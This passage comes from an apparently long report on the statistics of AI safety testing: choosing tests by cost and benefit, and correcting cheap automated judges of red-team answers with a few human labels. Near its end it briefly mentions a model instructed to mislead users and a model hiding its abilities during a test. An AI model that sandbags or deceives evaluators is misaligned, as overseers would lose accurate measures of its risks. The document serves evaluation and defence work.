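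A minimum set in bits can also remove the wrong test. A threshold of 0.1 bits would keep Test C, which provides 0.186 bits but has no decision value at a 10% chance of danger, and remove Test D, which provides 0.066 bits but is worth $1.775m. Setting the minimum in decision value avoids this mistake.

Overlap remains a problem with either kind of minimum. Suppose ten versions of one benchmark each provide 0.06 bits and cost $5,000. All ten would pass a threshold of 0.05 bits, and each would have 50 times A's ratio, even if the last nine only repeated the first. Their benefits add up to 0.6 bits, more than the 0.469 bits of uncertainty the developer started with, so some of that information must be counted more than once. Comparing the total with the starting uncertainty is an easy check for double counting, but it can miss overlap when the total is smaller.

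A minimum can also be too strict, because it would rule out Test B even if the developer could buy hundreds of independent copies. The developer should apply the minimum to the set of tests it would run as a whole.

### Correcting the estimates before dividing

The corrections to cost leave the chance errors in the benefit estimates. Statisticians often reduce such errors by shrinking each estimate towards zero:

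shrunken estimate = estimate × v / (v + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the estimate, and v is the variance of the true benefits across tests of the same kind. The formula assumes that a typical test has a benefit near zero, so it shrinks very uncertain estimates almost to zero and hardly changes precise ones.

If two estimates have the same standard error, though, the formula shrinks both by the same fraction and their order stays the same. Test B would fall behind Test A only if B's estimate were so much less certain that the formula multiplied it by less than about an eleventh of the factor it applied to A's. The developer must also estimate v from the few tests whose true benefit it knows.

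Subtracting a fixed amount from each estimate is more effective, because it removes a larger share of a small benefit. Subtracting 0.0024 bits from both estimates is enough to put A ahead, and any realistic estimate would have a larger error than that.

The next table compares several corrections using the earlier calculation with chance errors. The informative evaluation costs ten times as much as each worthless one, and its true benefit is three standard errors. Each figure is the probability that a worthless evaluation ranks first.

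| Rule | 1 worthless option | 10 worthless options |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | 38% | 99% |
| Square root of cost | 18% | 81% |
| Damping with the mean cost | 12% | 91% |
| Damping with the highest cost | 7% | 43% |
| Ratio after deducting two standard errors | 2% | 16% |
| Ignoring cost | 2% | 10% |

Damping with the mean cost works poorly when there are ten worthless options, because they lower the mean. Subtracting two standard errors works almost as well as ignoring cost, and it still lets the developer prefer the cheaper of two clearly informative tests. But about one time in six, the subtraction puts the informative evaluation below zero, and the developer then usually buys nothing.

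A developer could also set the deduction from its own data, using shadow features. These are copies of real features with their values shuffled, so any benefit they seem to have is due to chance. Klonecki uses shadow features in a two-step selection method for features that come in groups, such as the many results of a single blood test. A safety team could shuffle past test scores among its models and see how much information the shuffled scores seemed to provide.

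### How a parameter can favour a preferred test

Any adjustable parameter allows a developer to choose the ranking it wants. A team that wanted to avoid a month-long study could set ξ at $5,000, and a team that wanted to run it could set ξ at $20,000. Neither figure looks unreasonable, but each puts a different test first. The developer can reduce this risk by fixing the parameter before estimating the benefits, and by publishing the range of values over which the ranking holds.

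Net decision value can also be manipulated, because somebody has to estimate the losses. But those estimates concern real events, so outsiders can dispute them more easily than they can dispute an exponent. The developer can also check how much the estimates affect the result. With the other figures in the example unchanged, Test A is worth its $1m price if releasing a dangerous model would cost between about $20m and $615m. Below that range, the possible loss is too small to justify the test. Above it, the 0.6% chance that the model is dangerous despite a clear result carries such a large expected loss that the test no longer saves enough to cover its price.

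## Using a few expensive judgements to correct many cheap ones

A developer can combine a cheap measurement with an expensive one if both can score the same answers. It can buy many cheap scores and a few expensive ones, then use the expensive ones to correct the average of the cheap ones.

Much of safety testing involves this kind of scoring. A red-team exercise can produce thousands of answers, and somebody has to decide which are harmful. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts human evaluation at $5 per judgement, or $50,000 for one round. A language model can grade the answers for far less, but it makes mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that standard judges substantially overestimate how often attacks succeed.

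### How the correction works

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, call the cheap, error-prone grader the weak rater and the expensive, trusted one the strong rater. They want to know the average score that the strong rater would give if it scored every answer. Their method has three steps:

1. The weak rater scores every answer.
2. The strong rater also scores a random share of the answers, p.
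3. The developer takes the weak rater's average and adds the average difference between the two raters on the answers that both scored.

Suppose the weak rater grades 1,000 answers and marks 20% as harmful. People then check a random 100 of the 1,000. They find 12 harmful answers that the weak rater had passed and 2 harmless ones that it had marked as harmful. In this sample, the weak rater underestimated the share of harmful answers by (12 − 2)/100, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30%.

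More formally, the estimate is the average over all answers of

G + (H − G) × ξ / p

where G is the weak rater's score, H is the strong rater's score, and ξ is 1 if the strong rater scored the answer and 0 if not. When p is 10%, each difference counts ten times, because it also stands for nine answers that nobody checked. The estimate is right on average however bad the weak rater is, but a bad weak rater makes it less precise. With T answers, its variance is

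(V − E + E/p) / T

Here V is the variance of the strong rater's scores and E is the weak rater's mean squared error, measured against the strong rater.

### What share the strong rater should score

A larger p makes the correction more precise but leaves money for fewer answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives the share that minimises the variance for a fixed budget. If r is the weak rater's price divided by the strong rater's, the best share is

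p = √(r × E / (V − E)) if E < V / (1 + r), and p = 1 otherwise

The strong rater should therefore score a larger share of the answers when the weak rater makes larger errors. The best share also varies with the square root of the cost ratio, so if the weak rater becomes 100 times cheaper, the share falls only to a tenth of what it was. The square root was one of the cost exponents the developer could choose in the previous section, but here it follows from seeking the most precise estimate for the money.

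Suppose a developer has $5,000 to estimate what share of a model's answers are harmful, and the true share is 30%. A human judgement costs $5 and an automated one costs $0.05, so r is 0.01. The variance of the true scores is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For yes-or-no scores, the mean squared error is the share of answers that the weak rater gets wrong. The error is therefore half the variance if the weak rater is wrong 10.5% of the time, and a fifth of the variance if it is wrong 4.2% of the time.

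| What the developer buys | Automated scores | Human scores | Typical error of the estimate | Variance compared with human scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores only | 0 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 100% |
| Both, weak rater wrong on 10.5% (p = 10%) | 9,091 | 909 | 1.1 points | 60% |
| Both, weak rater wrong on 4.2% (p = 5%) | 16,667 | 833 | 0.8 points | 29% |
| Automated scores only, wrong on 10.5% | 100,000 | 0 | up to 10.5 points | |

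The combination lowers the variance by about 40% with the first weak rater and about 71% with the second. The developer could instead keep the precision of 1,000 human scores and spend about $3,000 with the first rater or $1,400 with the second.

A developer that ranked tests by benefit-cost ratio would end up in the last row, spending everything on automated scores. Compared with guessing the average every time, the first weak rater's score removes half of the squared error for a hundredth of the price of a human score, so its ratio is 50 times that of a human score. If all of the weak rater's mistakes were missed harms, the developer would report a harm rate of 19.5% with great confidence, and buying more scores would not move the figure any closer to 30%.

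In the best combination, people score only 10% of the answers but receive 91% of the money. If the automated score became another 100 times cheaper, its benefit-cost ratio would rise a hundredfold, but the best division of the money would hardly change. People would score 1% of a much larger set of answers and receive 99% of the money, and the variance would fall from 60% to 51% of what human scores alone would give. It cannot fall below 50%, because that is the weak rater's squared error as a share of the variance. A low price therefore cannot make up for a weak rater's errors in the combined estimate, although it can in the benefit-cost ratio.

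### When to reject the weak rater

According to Proposition 1, a developer should have the strong rater score everything once the weak rater's squared error reaches V / (1 + r), where V is the variance of the true scores and r is the weak rater's price divided by the strong rater's. If the weak rater's price is a hundredth of the strong rater's, this threshold is 99% of V. If the error is as large as V, the weak rater is not worth using even if it is free.

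The developer should actually give up on the weak rater somewhat sooner. The proposition assumes that it pays for a weak score on every answer, even if the strong rater scores them all. A developer that can drop the weak rater altogether saves that money too, and the break-even error is then

V × ((1 − r) / (1 + r))²

For the same money, adding the weak rater gives a more precise estimate than the strong rater alone only if the weak rater's mean squared error is below a certain share of the variance in the strong rater's scores. That share is 96% if the weak rater is 100 times cheaper, but only 67% if it is ten times cheaper. If the weak rater costs a tenth as much and its error is 80% of the variance, following the proposition means using both raters, which gives an estimate with about 7% more variance than the strong rater alone.

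The rule is particularly strict when harm is rare. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same answers to harmful requests. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand and counted 48 as successful attacks. At that rate, an evaluator's squared error exceeds the variance of the human labels once it gets 46 of the 1,040 answers wrong. The table applies the rule to four of the evaluators, assuming that a human label costs 100 times as much as an automated one.

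| Evaluator | Missed attacks | False alarms | Squared error as a share of the variance | Variance compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 50% | 61% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 59% | 69% |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 74% | 83% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 175% | reject |

OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92% of the answers, but calling every answer harmless would have agreed on 95%. The other three are worth using, although the best of them saves only about 39%. These figures depend on one person's idea of harm. Wan and colleagues point out that OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation.

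The rule uses the weak rater's raw scores, which can understate how useful they are. A grader that always scores 20 points too high has a large squared error, but the developer can remove it by subtracting 20. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore calibrate the weak rater's scores before using them. After the best possible rescaling, the squared error is a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between the two raters' scores. An error of half the variance then corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. OpenAI Moderation's correlation with the human labels was only about 0.21, so rescaling would reduce its error to about 96% of the variance, and using it would still save almost nothing.

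### Checking the hard cases more often

The strong rater can check some kinds of answer more often than others. Angelopoulos and colleagues' Proposition 2 covers the case where the developer can predict which answers the weak rater will get wrong. The developer should send each answer to the strong rater with a probability proportional to the square root of the weak rater's expected squared error on it, and should send every answer whose expected error is above a certain level. Weighting each difference between the two raters' scores by the inverse of its selection probability keeps the estimate right on average.

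In Wan and colleagues' data, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. People who labelled only the other 112 would have found 39 of the 48 successful attacks, compared with about five if they had labelled 112 answers at random. The developer would still need to check some of the undisputed answers, because all the evaluators can make the same mistake. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices, and describes the problem as a generalisation of Neyman's 1934 rule for dividing up a sample.

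### Results on real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both ways of sampling on existing data. In one test they estimated how often the strong rater would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's, using 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The strong rater was the majority verdict of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the weak rater was a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, trained to predict those verdicts. The researchers worked out the sampling rule from comparisons between other models. The version that checks doubtful cases more often estimated GPT-4's win rate to within about 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget that the strong rater alone would have needed.

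The result shows that the method works when the two raters are similar, but both were language models. Another test used human labels of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a document. Combining the raters also helped there, but checking doubtful cases more often was only slightly better than checking at random. The weak rater's stated uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. Perfect knowledge of those errors would often have made the saving much larger.

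A developer with a new kind of evaluation cannot calculate the best share until it knows how large the weak rater's errors are. Angelopoulos and colleagues dealt with this by having the strong rater score the first 200 examples. With this approach, the gains were smaller but still consistent. At $5 per judgement, those 200 scores would cost $1,000, a fifth of the budget in the example above, but they also count towards the final estimate.

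If harm is as rare as in Wan and colleagues' data, 200 labels would include only about nine harmful answers, so the estimate of the weak rater's error would be rough. A moderate error in p, the share of answers that humans check, would add little variance. A developer that checked 5% when the best share was 10% would have 63% of the variance of human scores alone, instead of 60%. The danger is relying on a weak rater that is nearly useless. If its error were really 90% of the variance, checking only 5% of answers would give 9% more variance than human scores alone.

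Setting p is much easier than setting the damping constant or the cost exponent, because the developer can measure everything p depends on, and a poor choice makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

### A study that bought too few expensive labels

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a similar square-root law for a slightly different method. They use a small set of expensive labels to learn what each cheap score is worth on the expensive scale, then convert all the cheap scores. The uncertainty in the result has two sources: the limited number of prompts, and the limited number of labels used to learn the conversion. The best number of labels per prompt is

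√(price of a cheap score / price of a label) × √(variance from the conversion / variance from the prompts)

with both variances expressed per item.

The experiment tested five versions of language models on 4,961 prompts. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano. The expensive "oracle" was GPT-5, not a person, and cost about 16 times as much. In one configuration, with 1,000 prompts and oracle labels for 5% of them, about 90% of the variance came from the conversion, although the labels accounted for only 44% of the spending. The best allocation makes those two shares equal, which here means labelling about 17% of the prompts.

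The best share of prompts to label doesn't depend on the budget, but Landesberg and Narayan explain that they chose 5% to save money. By their formula, about 490 prompts with 83 labels would have cost as much as 1,000 prompts with 50 labels and given about 25% less variance.

The main aim was to rank the five versions, which is easier than measuring how good each one is. With all the prompts and 5% of the labels, the method put 99% of pairs in the right order for $4.05, compared with $55 for labelling everything. Across all the configurations tested, it averaged 94%, compared with 91% for the raw judge scores, which used no labels. The labels made much more difference to the accuracy of the scores themselves. The usual 95% confidence intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. A developer that only wants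 to know which of two models is safer may need few expensive labels, but one that compares a score with a release threshold needs enough to estimate that score accurately.

The study also shows that a correction can fail when it is reused on a new model. Landesberg and Narayan learned the conversion from one model's answers and applied it to the others. It worked for three of them, but it scored a model that they had told to confuse and mislead users 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend checking each new model with 50 to 200 fresh labels, and such a check caught this failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test was less vulnerable to the problem, because it took only the sampling rule and the calibration from other models, and the strong rater still checked a sample of the new answers.

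### When human checking alone is cheaper

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that using a judge often costs more than it saves. They studied a third method, in which human labels serve only to measure the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a share s of a model's correct answers, a share α of its wrong answers and a share q of all its answers, the model's true accuracy is

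θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

When the gap between s and α is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates. The judge route is cheaper than checking a random sample by hand only if

(√A + √(r × D))² < θ(1 − θ)

Here r is the price of a judge's decision divided by that of a human label. D is q(1 − q) / (s − α)², which reflects the limited number of judge decisions. A reflects the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates, and equals

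(θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α)))² / (s − α)²

If the judge is free, the condition becomes A < θ(1 − θ). Only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge met this easier condition on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and none of the 56 did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Once Choi and colleagues included the judge's running costs, those six pairings paid off only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At $5 per label, five of the six would be worthwhile.

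Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 80.5% of the time on this benchmark, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well.

These results are stronger evidence against this particular correction than against automated judges. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The judge is then right 84% of the time. Under Choi and colleagues' method, using this judge would multiply the human labels needed by about 3.8. Under Angelopoulos and colleagues' method, the same judge, if free, would save about 19% of the labels, provided the developer first replaced each verdict with the chance that the answer is correct, which is 0.86 for an accepted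 answer and 0.33 for a rejected one. The second method does better because it also uses the human labels to measure the model's accuracy directly.

Measuring the judge's error rates separately helps when the labelled examples aren't drawn from the answers being tested, because the mix of outcomes may differ between the two. Landesberg and Narayan varied that mix in the labelled set without changing the test set. Their own method's estimates were off by up to 0.14 on a 0–1 scale, while a correction like Choi and colleagues' stayed close to the truth. A developer that can label a random sample of the answers it is testing doesn't need this protection.

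Choi and colleagues also used the model's stated confidence in each answer, which costs almost nothing to collect. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence and checked a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. This method works even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. But checking the same number of answers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most of the answers were in a few large groups.

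### What the method cannot measure

All these methods estimate an average, which the most important failures may hardly affect. Suppose one answer in 10,000 gives real help with a weapon, and the weak rater doesn't recognise such answers. In the $5,000 example, people would check 909 of 9,091 answers and have about a 9% chance of seeing a dangerous one. The estimated rate would be zero if they saw none and 0.11%, eleven times the true rate, if they saw one. Those errors cancel out over many repetitions, but the developer runs the evaluation once. The developer would be more likely to find such a failure with a red-team exercise, or by having people read everything a very sensitive screening test flags.

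The two raters must also be able to score the same items. The method therefore suits grading answers, plans or transcripts, but it does not settle the choice between Test A and Test B, which each produce one verdict per model. A benchmark question about virology cannot be paired with a novice's eight weeks in a laboratory, so a developer could correct the benchmark with a human study only by running both on many models.

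The correction can only bring the estimate closer to the strong rater's judgement. If experts disagree, as Anthropic's three chemists did, the corrected average will depend on which of them the developer hires. Wan and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in their own labelling, where a person may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country because they cannot tell that it is false. If a model hides its abilities during a test, both raters will score the same misleading answers, and the difference between their scores will not reveal that the model did so.
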